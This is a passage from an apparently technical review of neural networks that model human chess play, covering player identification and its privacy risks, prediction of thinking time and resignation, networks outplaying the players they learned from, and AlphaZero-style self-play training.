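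Many players can be recognised by their openings alone. The five-move baseline, which had no information about the rules, the board or what makes a move good, identified 92.9% of players in a pool of 2,844. Openings are part of style, since players of equal strength differ in them, but a program that recognises players this way has learned their repertoires and nothing about how they handle unfamiliar positions. We can't tell from an identification score alone which kind of knowledge a network has.

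### Networks trained without names

Players can be identified from their games even when usernames and opening moves are removed, so game records carry personal information. These experiments don't show whether a network trained on the whole population would separate individuals on its own, because in all of them the researchers told the program which games belonged to the same person. The stylometry network recognises players it never trained on, but it learned to do so from labelled games.

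There is some reason to expect that a network trained without player labels will separate individual players only weakly. Inferring who is moving would improve its predictions, as inferring strength does. But a network that reads one game at a time, as Karvonen's did, has only the earlier moves of that game to use. Even with ten games per player, excluding the openings, McIlroy-Young and colleagues' copies identified only 11% of players. Once a network has inferred a player's strength and rough type, working out exactly who is playing probably improves its predictions little.

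The results with unmodified Maia-2 support the same conclusion. Fitting only a personal embedding raised accuracy by about half a percentage point, both for Tang and colleagues' amateurs and for the 16 leading players. Accuracy rose more after Tang and colleagues retrained the whole network on named prototypes. This suggests that population training had not already encoded individual differences in a form that fitting an embedding could use, though it doesn't rule out their presence elsewhere in the network. A direct test would train a probe to identify equally rated players from the internal states of a network trained without player names, and compare its accuracy with that of the five-move baseline.

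### Privacy

The most immediate risk is that someone could link a player's accounts. A player may keep an anonymous account to try out new ideas or to hide when they are online, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that stylometry could connect it to their main one. They note that the people who depend most on anonymity are often those with the least power. The risk depends heavily on what the searcher already knows. With a short list of suspects and known games by each, 100 games would usually be enough to identify the player. None of these experiments searched all of the roughly 11 million players on Lichess, and accuracy falls as the pool grows.

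Changing openings gives players some protection, but they then have to play positions they know less well. The warning also applies outside chess, since driving and phone use produce sequences of decisions to which the same approach could apply.

Imitation carries further risks. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* raises the possibility of practising against a copy of a particular opponent before a match, or of replacing someone's work with that of a model built from it. The people copied in that study had played in public, and the researchers removed their usernames, but that does not mean they had agreed to be imitated.

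## Thinking time, resignation and clock pressure

The clock times in a game record show how long a player spent on each move, which hints at how hard the player found it. In the sample game from Lichess, White spent nine of the last eleven seconds on b3, so White was probably struggling with the position, not just hurrying. Some researchers train networks to predict how long a player will think. Others give the network the time left on the clock to help it predict the move.

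### How long people think

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, found that professional chess players were less likely to find the best move when they thought longer. They collected 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players rated at least 2500, leaving out each player's first fifteen moves. These players thought for 2.7 minutes per move on average and chose Stockfish's preferred move 56.5% of the time. Among moves by the same player in the same game, each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of finding the best move.

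The likely reason is that players decide for themselves when to stop thinking. They play an obvious recapture at once and are usually right, and when they think for ten minutes, it is often because no move looks clearly best. Consistent with this, players took about half a minute less when the best move was a full pawn better than the second best than when the two were equally good. They took longer when Stockfish had to examine more continuations, and about a minute longer for every ten extra minutes on their clock. After adjusting for these factors, the drop per minute of thought shrank from 2.3 points to 1.6.

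Sunde and colleagues explain the rest with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the options and stops once one is far enough ahead. If people don't know in advance how much the options differ, a long wait is a sign that the difference is small, and late choices are more often wrong. A simpler explanation for part of it may be that the measures of difficulty come from an engine, and a position that Stockfish resolves quickly can still be hard for a person.

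None of this means that thinking makes moves worse. Earlier experiments, which Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) review in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, found that both experts and novices play better when they have more time. Russek and colleagues themselves asked whether players spend their time where it pays. For positions from 12.49 million Lichess games, they calculated the benefit of thinking:

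ΔU = U(best move found by a deep search) − U(move chosen at a glance)

Here U is the chance of winning after a move, estimated with a Stockfish search to depth 15, and the glance is a Stockfish search to depth 1. If the glance returns a capture that leaves a winning chance of 0.20, and the depth-15 search returns a move that leaves 0.60, the benefit is 0.40. If both searches return the same move, the benefit is zero.

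Players thought longer when the benefit was larger, at all eleven of the site's standard time limits. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.40, they thought about 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games and about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely, although Russek and colleagues call this difference modest. The difference remained when they replaced the depth-one search with a network trained to imitate the moves of lower-rated players.

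A player can't know what calculation will reveal before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also computed an expected benefit, which treats the true value of each candidate move as uncertain. This predicted thinking times better. Players thought longer when a deep search might have changed their first choice, even if it would in fact have confirmed it. This fits the professionals' results. Calculation helps in positions where the first impression is misleading, so people think longer there and still make more mistakes.

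These findings describe when people think, but Russek and colleagues stress that they have not identified the process behind this pattern. Players may estimate the value of thinking, or they may follow rules of thumb that give similar results. Their timing is also not ideal. A player who perfectly weighed the benefits of thinking against the time it uses would speed up steadily as the clock ran down, but people were slowest with a moderate amount of time left.

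### Allie

Allie, the transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained on blitz games, predicts how long a player will think and when they will resign, as well as their next move. It processes a game much as a language model processes text. Its vocabulary is the 1,968 possible moves, each written as a starting and a destination square, plus tokens for the time limit and for how the game ended. The players' ratings come first in the sequence, as mixtures of a weak and a strong embedding like those in Maia-3. Allie never receives a board, so it must infer the position from the moves. It does this well enough that, even in games of random moves, its first choice is legal 99.9% of the time.

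Three outputs read the network's final internal state. One gives a probability to each move, one estimates how many seconds the player will take, and one estimates the result, from −1 for a Black win to 1 for a White win. For each move in a game, the training penalty is

−ln p(move) + (predicted seconds − actual seconds)² + (predicted result − actual result)²

Allie learns to judge positions only from who won the game, without engine evaluations. Its estimates predict game results about as well as Stockfish's do.

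Zhang and colleagues began training Allie from the weights of GPT-2, a language model trained on web pages, and replaced its word embeddings with new ones for chess moves. Allie is therefore not strictly domain-restricted, although training on 91 million chess games may have erased whatever GPT-2 had learned about people.

Allie predicts resignation as a token, as it does moves, so it needs no separate output for resigning. In testing, Zhang and colleagues counted Allie as resigning only if this token was more probable than every legal move and the predicted result for the player was below −0.9. By this rule, Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the person resigned and in 0.1% of the others.

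Because a player resigns at most once in a game, even a low false-alarm rate could make many of Allie's resignations wrong. The training games average about 73 tokens, so if half of them end in resignation, 14,500 positions would contain about 100 resignations. Allie would find 86 of them and resign wrongly about 14 times, so about six in seven of its resignations would be correct. That is a good result, but in most of the other positions nobody would consider resigning, so the 0.1% false-alarm rate doesn't show how well Allie separates hopeless positions where people resign from those where they play on. A simple rule, such as resigning whenever an engine gives almost no chance of winning, would be a useful comparison, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

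The correlation between predicted and actual thinking times was 0.697, so the predictions account for about half of the variation. Again there is no simple baseline for comparison, and the move number alone would predict some of the variation, since people play familiar openings quickly. Allie receives the time limit of the game but, as far as Zhang and colleagues describe it, not the time remaining, so it can't directly distinguish a player with four minutes left from one with ten seconds.

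Allie tends to predict shorter times than people take. Zhang and colleagues point out that players make most blitz moves in under five seconds, so a short guess is usually close. The squared penalty also contributes, because predicting the average minimizes it. Suppose nine players recapture a piece after 2 seconds and a tenth player thinks for 32. The best single prediction is 5 seconds, which matches none of the ten times and is far too short for the longest.

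### Searching longer where people think longer

Zhang and colleagues used the predicted time to decide how much Allie should search. In their adaptive version, the number of continuations it examines before a move is

N = ⌊c × predicted seconds⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down and the constant c gives an average of 50 continuations per move. If the average prediction were 5 seconds, c would be 10, and Allie would examine 10 continuations where it expected a person to think for one second and 200 where it expected twenty. The search relies on Allie's own move probabilities and its own estimates of the result, so it uses no outside chess knowledge.

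They tested four versions of Allie, and the Maia network nearest to each opponent's rating, in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They grouped opponents into bands of 200 rating points and calculated each program's performance rating in each band. For example, a program that scores 75% against players rated 1500 has a performance rating of 1693. The gap in the table is the difference between a program's performance rating and its opponents' average rating, so a perfectly matched program would have a gap of zero.

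| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100s | Performance against 2500s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest Maia network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie set to 2500, always its top choice | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 continuations for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

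The two versions with search do the same amount on average and differ only in how they divide it among positions. Against players rated 2500, searching longer where a person would think longer added 210 rating points. The behavioural findings would lead us to expect this gain. If people think longer where calculation helps, a network that learns when they think longer also learns where search is useful, even though nobody labelled any position as critical.

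If the games were spread evenly, each program played about 190 per band, so each performance rating is uncertain by about 25 points. Even a perfectly matched program would show an average gap of about 20 points by chance. The 210-point difference is well outside this uncertainty, but the difference between average gaps of 49 and 80 is less certain.

A model can closely match human players' strength without closely matching their behaviour. Allie's two versions with search predicted human moves equally often, so adaptive search made it stronger but not measurably better at choosing the moves people choose. Both versions were slightly too strong against beginners.

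In a survey after the games, 28.9% of respondents strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia, though everyone knew they were playing a program. Several respondents complained of long pauses when only one move made sense. A player rated 1998 found it odd that Allie took a few seconds to capture a rook at the end of a combination, because a person would have planned the capture a move earlier. How long people think depends partly on what they have already worked out, which a network has to infer from the moves.

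### Giving the network the clock

Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, a single-author preprint, takes the opposite approach. Otter receives the clock as input and doesn't predict thinking time. It is a network with 15.3 million adjustable numbers, trained on 117 million rapid games that Lichess users played in 2024. Besides the board and the ratings, it receives the last twenty moves, the category of time limit and two numbers that describe the clock:

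f₁ = time left / starting time

f₂ = seconds added per move / starting time

f₁ is the player's remaining time divided by the starting time, and f₂ is the time added after each move divided by the starting time. A player with 30 seconds left in a ten-minute game has f₁ = 0.05, and if the game adds five seconds after each move, f₂ is about 0.008. Dividing by the starting time means that five minutes left in a ten-minute game counts as the same pressure as seven and a half minutes left in a fifteen-minute game. A small network converts f₁ and f₂ into 64 numbers, which Otter joins to the ratings, the time limit and a summary of the recent moves. Otter adds the result to the queries in every attention layer, much as Maia-2 does with ratings, so the clock can change which features of the board count most.

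The preprint is inconsistent about this input. Its formulas use the mover's remaining time and the added seconds, while its list of inputs gives both players' remaining time. This matters because people may play differently when the opponent is about to run out of time.

Kumar S tested three versions on 1.1 million positions from February 2025, with equal numbers from eleven rating bands.

| Input | Accuracy | Gain |
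|---|---|---|
| Board and ratings | 47.61% | |
| Adding the last twenty moves | 52.85% | +5.24 |
| Adding the time limit and clock | 55.23% | +2.38 |

The gain from the last step was 2.1 to 2.5 points in every rating band. Otter adds the time limit and the clock in a single step, so the test doesn't show how much each contributes.

Kumar S concludes that ignoring earlier moves is the main limitation of networks that use only the position. But Maia-2 receives only the position and the ratings, and it reached 53.25% accuracy, more than Otter did with the move history. The test sets differ, and Otter's includes the first moves of each game, which its simplest version predicted badly. Even without each side's first five moves, that version would score only about 49%.

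Those opening moves are also where the additions helped most, raising accuracy from 39.5% to 52.1%. That early in the game, the board already shows most of the moves played and the clocks are nearly full, so neither addition provides much new information. The simplest version probably had not learned to read the board well, and the list of moves made up for this. In Maia-3, seven past positions added only 1.4 points. The gain from the clock may be inflated for the same reason. Dziwniel and Lu found an overall gain of 0.7 points from clock times, although they tested on different kinds of game.

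Otter's 2-point lead over Maia-2 is also uncertain, because Kumar S copied Maia-2's score from Tang and colleagues, who tested on other games. Kumar S cites Sunde and colleagues as showing that faster decisions are worse, but they found the opposite. The best evidence in the preprint may be a test that shortened the move history. Otter scored 54.0% with the last five moves, 55.0% with ten and 55.2% with twenty. As with Maia-3, most of the benefit comes from the latest moves, which suggests that the history helps more by showing the current threat and plan than by showing the player's lasting traits.

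Maia-3 does not model clock pressure. Its 30-second cutoff applies to both training and testing, and would have excluded the entire sample game, including the blunders. The cutoff gives a clearer picture of how people with a given rating choose moves when they have time to think, but Maia-3 has learned nothing about how they play when short of time.

Dziwniel and Lu compared the released Maia-3, which does not receive the clock, with a network of the same size that does, using 1.49 million positions from after both training periods. Their network was 1.34 points ahead overall and 4.92 points ahead in the most severe time trouble. The clock is not the only difference, because their network was ahead even on positions filtered the way Maia-3's were, and the two networks also differ in training data and methods.

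To estimate how much the clock contributed, Dziwniel and Lu shuffled the time inputs so that positions had the wrong clock times. This removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points. Shuffling probably overstates the clock's value, though, because a network that relies on an input performs worse with false values than if it had been trained without that input. Leaving the clock out of training had removed only 2.5 points in severe time trouble.

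### Hesitation as evidence of a state of mind

Allie models human players more broadly than Maia because it also predicts how long they think and when they resign. But a network could learn to predict thinking time without representing anything like the player's uncertainty.

How long someone thinks depends on how hard they find the position, which can't be read directly from the board or the move. Predicting thinking time well requires estimating that difficulty, and Allie's adaptive search shows that its estimate is good enough to guide calculation. All three of its outputs are computed from the same internal state, so training could favour a single estimate of difficulty that affects both the predicted move and the predicted time.

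But difficulty may be mostly a property of the position. The measures Sunde and colleagues used, such as the gap between the two best moves, contain no information about the player, yet they still predict thinking time. Allie could rely on similar cues without representing what the player finds confusing.

Allie also predicts the thinking time and the move independently of each other, given the game so far. If, in the earlier example, the nine players who moved after 2 seconds all recaptured and the one who thought for 32 seconds found a surprising retreat, Allie would at best predict 5 seconds and a 90% chance of recapturing. In play, it would pause for 5 seconds and then usually recapture, which none of the ten players did. A model of deliberation would produce either a quick recapture or a slow retreat. The professional games show that people's thinking times and moves are linked in this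 way, since quick moves were more often the best ones. A network could learn the link if the thinking time appeared in the sequence just before each move, so that the move prediction could depend on it.

Resignation seems to reveal more about a player's state of mind, because people resign when they lose hope. One opponent, rated 1640, wrote that Allie seemed to become "demotivated" as it was losing, but a simpler explanation is that people often play worse in lost positions before they resign, and Allie learned both habits from their games. Zhang and colleagues also created part of the link between hopelessness and resignation by allowing Allie to resign only when its predicted result was very poor.

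A probe and an intervention could help to show whether Allie represents hesitation separately from the difficulty of choosing a move. Researchers could look for a direction in its internal states that tracks how long people of a given rating think, then push the states along it while keeping the input moves the same. If only the predicted time rose, the two representations would be separate. If the move probabilities also shifted towards the mistakes that players of that rating make when they are unsure, one representation of difficulty would be affecting both thinking time and move choice. Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment.

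## Why a network can outplay the people it learned from

A network that imitates human moves can play better than any of the people it imitated, even without tree search. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on games between weak players, and two of the networks outplayed the best of those players. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the work on Allie.) The *Transcendence* team attributes this to weak players often making different mistakes, so the most popular move in a position can be good even when few of the players are good.

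### Beating the best player

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues define transcendence for a network that learns from k players. For each position in the training data, the network sees the move of one player, picked at random. A reward measures how good a move is, for instance by the mover's chance of winning afterwards, and R is the average reward over a set of test positions. If f_1 to f_k are the players and f̂ is the network, transcendence means

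R(f̂) > max_i R(f_i)

The network has to beat the best player in its training data, which is harder than beating the average one. If it learned the data perfectly and played each move as often as the players did, it would score exactly their average:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ_i R(f_i)

Suppose three players find the right move in 50%, 60% and 70% of positions. The network finds it in 60%, the average of the three, which is better than the weakest player but worse than the best. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so in this setting a network that only imitates never outplays the best player it learned from. Allie's results against weak opponents fit this. When Zhang and colleagues had it sample its moves at its opponents' level, it was about as strong as the 1100-rated players it faced.

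### How temperature turns imitation into a vote

To do better, the network has to stop playing moves as often as people do. Sampling temperature, written t, controls this. If the network gives move a the probability p(a), then at temperature t it plays the move with probability

p_t(a) ∝ p(a)^(1/t)

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. At t = 1 nothing changes. At t = 0.5 every probability is squared before the rescaling, which favours the likely moves, and as t approaches zero the network plays only its top move.

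Suppose three players each err in a different third of positions, and each position has one right move and one tempting wrong one. Each player is right two thirds of the time. In any position, two of the three find the right move, so the network learns to give it a probability of 2/3. If the network samples at temperature 1, it does no better than the players. At temperature 0.5 it is right (4/9)/(4/9 + 1/9) = 80% of the time, and if it always takes its top move it is never wrong. Taking the top move is like following a majority vote of the players, and here the two who are right always outvote the one who errs.

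Picking the most common move fails when players share a mistake. If 60% of them choose the same wrong move, a network that always plays its top move will play it every time, even though the other 40% choose a better one. In such positions, lowering the temperature makes the network play worse.

| Players' choices in a position | Right at t = 1 | Right at t = 0.5 | Right with the top move |
|---|---|---|---|
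| 2/3 right, 1/3 wrong | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| 40% right, 60% share one wrong move | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| 40% right, 20% on each of three wrong moves | 40% | 57% | 100% |

The last row shows that the right move can win the vote without a majority, as long as it is more popular than any single wrong move. A crowd can therefore vote correctly even when most of its members choose wrong moves, if their errors are spread across different moves.

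Zhang, Zhu and colleagues state the condition for transcendence in terms of f̂_max, the network that always plays its top move. If

R(f̂_max) > max_i R(f_i)

then there is some temperature below 1 at which the network transcends, and it also transcends at every lower temperature. The reverse holds too. The proof is short, because as the temperature falls, the network's play approaches that of f̂_max and so does its average reward. (Their formula for temperature uses exp(p/t) instead of p^(1/t). The two agree as t approaches zero, which is all the proof needs, but exp(p/t) doesn't leave the probabilities unchanged at t = 1, so the experiments presumably used the ordinary form.)

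This condition doesn't specify when the most popular move is a good one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that it is in two special cases. In the first, a single player picks at random from all the legal moves a share ρ of the time and otherwise plays the best move. Even if ρ is 0.9 and there are 30 legal moves, the best move has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13 and every other move 0.03. A network that copies this weak player but always takes the most likely move therefore plays perfectly. The second case has several specialists, each perfect in some positions and random in the rest, and the arithmetic is similar.

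Both cases assume that errors are spread evenly over the legal moves, which is not how people play. CSSLab (2020), the group behind Maia, points out that if weak players mixed good moves with random blunders, no network could predict the blunders. Yet Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time even when it is a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured. In those positions, a network that always plays its top move would repeat the player's blunder. In one of the team's examples, the pawn move b6 is tempting but wrong, and their networks predict that people will stop playing it at a rating of around 1500. The networks for lower ratings would play b6 every time, although some of the players they learned from presumably saw that it was wrong.

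### The experiment with capped ratings

To test the idea in real chess, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. The first was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. They called these networks ChessFormers, which are different from the Chessformer design that Monroe and colleagues used for Maia-3. As with Karvonen's networks, the input was only the text of the games, without ratings.

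Each network played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001, where the network nearly always plays its top move, to 1.5. To put the results on the Lichess scale, the researchers had first rated the three Stockfish levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142, using several hundred games against Maia programs on the site.

At temperature 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere the researchers put the first at about 1450. The first network therefore outplayed the best players in its data by roughly 450 to 500 points, and the second by roughly 200. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

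To find where in a game the gain comes from, they then took 100 games that the 1000-capped network had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. In each position, they drew 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 and compared Stockfish's estimates of the winning chances after each choice.

| Temperature | Average winning chance | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
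| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The lowest temperature produced an average gain of 2.15 percentage points per move, but most positions gained little, while some gained more than five points. This fits the voting explanation, because a weak player often plays reasonable moves for a long stretch and then makes one serious blunder, which is when a vote among many players helps most.

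### Why the third network fell short

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the players in the third data set were too alike. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. To test this, they measured how varied people's moves were in roughly 3,000 common positions for each cap, each with at least 100 recorded moves. They used entropy, which is zero when everyone plays the same move and highest when all legal moves are equally popular. Entropy fell as the cap rose, as they had predicted.

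This is fairly weak support, because it rests on a trend across three data sets and entropy doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. If half the players open with the king's pawn and half with the queen's pawn, the entropy is high, but there is no mistake for a vote to correct. The common positions also come mostly from openings and endgames.

A network of this size may also be unable to play much above 1500 without being given the board position. Karvonen's larger network was the same size and also played below the average rating of its training games. If 1500 is near the limit, the third network would fall short because of its own errors, which the theory leaves out because it assumes a network that has learned its players' choices perfectly from unlimited data.

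### Maia and Allie against their target ratings

The Maia networks offer a rough check, since they too play their top move. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues state that each network plays above the ratings it was trained on. They compare playing the 1100 network to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, who tend to average out their individual mistakes. The networks' ratings on Lichess support the claim for the weakest one but not for the strongest.

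| Network | Players it imitates | Rating or performance with its top move |
|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer, capped at 1000 | up to 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 |
| ChessFormer, capped at 1300 | up to 1300 | about 1500 |
| Maia for 1100s | 1100 to 1199 | 1459 in blitz, 1510 in rapid |
| Maia for 1900s | 1900 to 1999 | 1644 in blitz, 1751 in rapid |
| Allie, set to 2500 | 2500 | 2260 against players rated 2500 |

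The Maia networks' ratings come from the Lichess pages of the accounts that run them. The 1100 network's blitz rating is 260 points above the top of its training band, so it meets the definition of transcendence, as far as ratings can measure it. The 1900 network is 149 points below its target in rapid and 256 below in blitz. Allie also falls short at high ratings. Always playing its top move made it stronger against opponents rated 2500, but it still lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400.

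These networks thus gain the most at low ratings, and above some level they fall behind the people they imitate. This is probably because a vote removes the players' individual errors but not the network's own, which matter more as the players get better. A strong player often chooses a move after calculating several moves ahead. A network without search has to guess the same move from the look of the position, and when it guesses wrong, the mistake may be one the players don't make, so a vote can't correct it.

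### Doubts about the measurements

The ratings in the table come from different kinds of opponent, so exact comparisons are unreliable. The ChessFormers never played people. Their ratings depend on Stockfish's, which depend on the Maia programs' ratings, which in turn depend on games against people and other programs on Lichess. Karvonen put Stockfish's weakest setting at about 1300, while Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured their lowest level at 1552, though the two numbers need not agree because the settings and scales differ. If the ChessFormer ratings were 250 points too high, the 1300-capped network would have no advantage and the 1000-capped network's advantage would roughly halve.

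Chance also makes the ratings uncertain. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a network that plays in a style described in words, gives a margin of about 50 points either way for a rating based on 200 games and about 30 for one based on 1,000. The ChessFormers played 300 games at each temperature, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 200 points, but it could well determine whether the third network's rating is slightly above its cap or slightly below.

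A single rating may not describe these networks well. The version of Allie that always played its top move performed over 450 points higher against 2500-rated players than against 1100-rated ones, whereas a human whose results fit the Elo formula would perform at about the same level against both. The Maia network for 1100s has a blitz rating of 1459, but in Zhang and colleagues' study the Maia network nearest to each opponent's rating performed at only 1251 against 1100-rated players. The Maia accounts on Lichess also use opening books because, according to CSSLab's *maia-chess*, the networks would otherwise play the same move every time. An opponent who had beaten a network without a book might win again by repeating the same moves, which would lower the network's rating.

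The players earned their ratings under time pressure, which doesn't affect a network that answers almost at once. By Badanin's count, 24.5% of blitz games on Lichess end because somebody runs out of time, and the clock caused some of the blunders and losses that kept a player's rating at 1000. The networks may therefore have exceeded the cap partly because they weren't short of time. On the other hand, the test counted a game as lost when a ChessFormer failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, whereas Lichess doesn't let people play illegal moves. Near temperature zero, the five attempts would nearly always give the same move, so this rule probably loses the networks some points.

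### Later work

A low temperature can improve a network's play by keeping it from choosing moves it gave low probabilities, so the gain alone isn't a sign of a vote among people. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) compares chess networks that improved through self-play. Their ratings were within about 30 points of each other when they played their top moves, but spread over about 670 points when they sampled. The networks whose probabilities were more spread out did worse because they spent some of their turns on moves they had given low probabilities. Some of the ChessFormers' improvement between temperature 1 and 0.001 probably has the same cause. The majority-vote argument has to explain why the ChessFormers became stronger than the best players in their data, and their gain over their own play at temperature 1 doesn't show that they did.

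In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a follow-up to the original study with several of the same researchers, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the vote with errors they could control. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, and trained a small language model on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

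This result is clear but unsurprising, because the researchers drew each expert's errors independently. With 100 experts, about 20 give the right answer and the other 80 are spread across many wrong ones, as in the last row of the worked example. Abreu and colleagues note that people without expertise often share misconceptions, so a vote isn't reliable in general.

A network can also outplay every player it learned from without a lower temperature, through what the ChessFormer paper calls skill selection. The proof that plain imitation only matches the average assumes that every player is equally likely to have faced each position. Suppose Ann finds the right move in 90% of sharp positions and 50% of quiet ones, while Ben does the reverse. Over an equal mix of positions, each is right 70% of the time. If Ann supplied 80% of the moves in the sharp positions and Ben 80% in the quiet ones,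 a network that samples at temperature 1 is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time. Something like this may happen in chess, because players steer towards openings they know. The ChessFormer experiment doesn't separate this effect from the majority vote that a low temperature produces.

### A stronger player made of human choices

A network that outplays its players in this way is still modelling them, because each move is its best guess at the most popular human choice. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues stress that they found only the removal of errors, and no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. Self-play engines become strong in a different way. Karvonen's skill vector differs from both, because it seems to push a network towards imitating stronger players instead of the consensus of all players.

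Lowering the temperature improves the network's play but makes its probabilities less accurate. In the earlier example of castling or pushing a pawn, a temperature of 0.5 changes the correct probabilities from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.69 and 0.31 and raises the average penalty from 0.67 to 0.69. If the network gave castling a probability of 1, the penalty would be infinite whenever somebody pushed the pawn. Move-matching accuracy doesn't change. To predict how often players err, researchers should therefore use the network's probabilities at temperature 1, not its play at a low temperature.

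The vote removes mistakes that only a few players make, including some that distinguish one person from another, and keeps those that most players at that level make. A network can therefore get a stronger player's results without that player's habits. The Maia network for players rated 1100 has a blitz rating of 1459. In the Maia team's example, people stop playing b6 near that level, but the network would still play it.

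## Training without human games

The networks described so far all learned from moves that people chose, even when the networks became stronger than those people. Self-play engines such as AlphaZero train only on games played by versions of themselves. They still choose many of the same moves as people, and researchers have found human chess ideas in their internal states. Either information about people reaches these networks in some other way, or people and engines discover the same things about the game.

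### The training loop

DeepMind first trained a program this way for Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround territory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes this program, AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* and called the result AlphaZero.

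Training starts from a network with random values. For each position the network outputs a probability for every move and a value v, its estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. To choose a move, the program runs a tree search guided by these outputs. It follows a path of moves from the current position, and at each step it takes the move a with the highest

Q(a) + k × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

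Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and k is a constant. The search tries probable moves early, but a move's bonus shrinks each time it is visited, so the visits shift towards moves with a high Q(a). When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds that value to the averages of the moves along the path. AlphaGo Zero repeated this 1,600 times for each move it played, which took about 0.4 seconds.

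The share of visits that each move received gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually much better than the network's own, because the search has checked the network's suggestions against what follows from them. The program picks moves from π for both sides until the game ends, and the rules of the game determine the result z. Some added noise makes sure that the search occasionally tries moves the network thinks little of. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce

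loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) ln p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's probabilities, p. The third is λ (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero) times the sum of the squares of the network's adjustable numbers, θ. It discourages extreme values that would let the network memorise its games.

Suppose the search gave three moves 70%, 20% and 10% of its visits, while the network had given them probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The network's value was 0.3, and the side to move went on to win. The value error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and the cross-entropy is 0.99. The lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.80, reached when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. Maia is trained with the same cross-entropy penalty, but its target is one person's move instead of the search's division of visits.

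The improved network then guides the next searches, which provide better targets for the next round of training. The network stays weaker than the search it imitates. On the AlphaGo Zero team's Elo scale, the full program reached 5,185, but its network reached only 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero's chess rating passed Stockfish's after four hours of training on several thousand specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

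### AlphaGo Zero and a network trained on human games

For comparison, the AlphaGo Zero team trained a network of the same design on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. They kept the form of the loss but set the target to 1 for the move the person played and 0 for every other move. They then tested the networks on games between professionals. The error in the last column is the mean squared error divided by four, so a program that always predicted an even game would score 0.25.

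| Network | Size | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 20 blocks | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days | 40 blocks | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network had learned from amateurs, but it predicted professional moves 5.3 percentage points more accurately than a self-play network of the same size. The self-play networks were better at predicting the winners of games. (One sentence in the manuscript reports the opposite, but the manuscript's own table contradicts it.) The self-play program also beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, which the team took as a sign that it was learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

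Some of the difference in predicting winners comes from the training setup. The team weighted the human-trained network's value error at only 0.01 to keep it from memorising results, and the network learned from a fixed set of games, whereas self-play keeps producing new ones. But even a real advantage would not require any information about people. Professionals rarely waste a winning position, so a program that can tell who stands better will predict their results well. A small lead is a much less reliable predictor among beginners, because either player may make a losing mistake. The study doesn't include a test on beginners' games, which would show whether AlphaGo Zero's values describe Go itself or how people play it.

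The self-play network matched nearly half of the professionals' moves without seeing any of them in training, and the larger, much stronger one matched more. Both probably did so just by playing well, as Stockfish and Leela do in chess. The 5.3 points that human data added are better evidence of something specific to people, such as conventions about which of several equally good moves to play.

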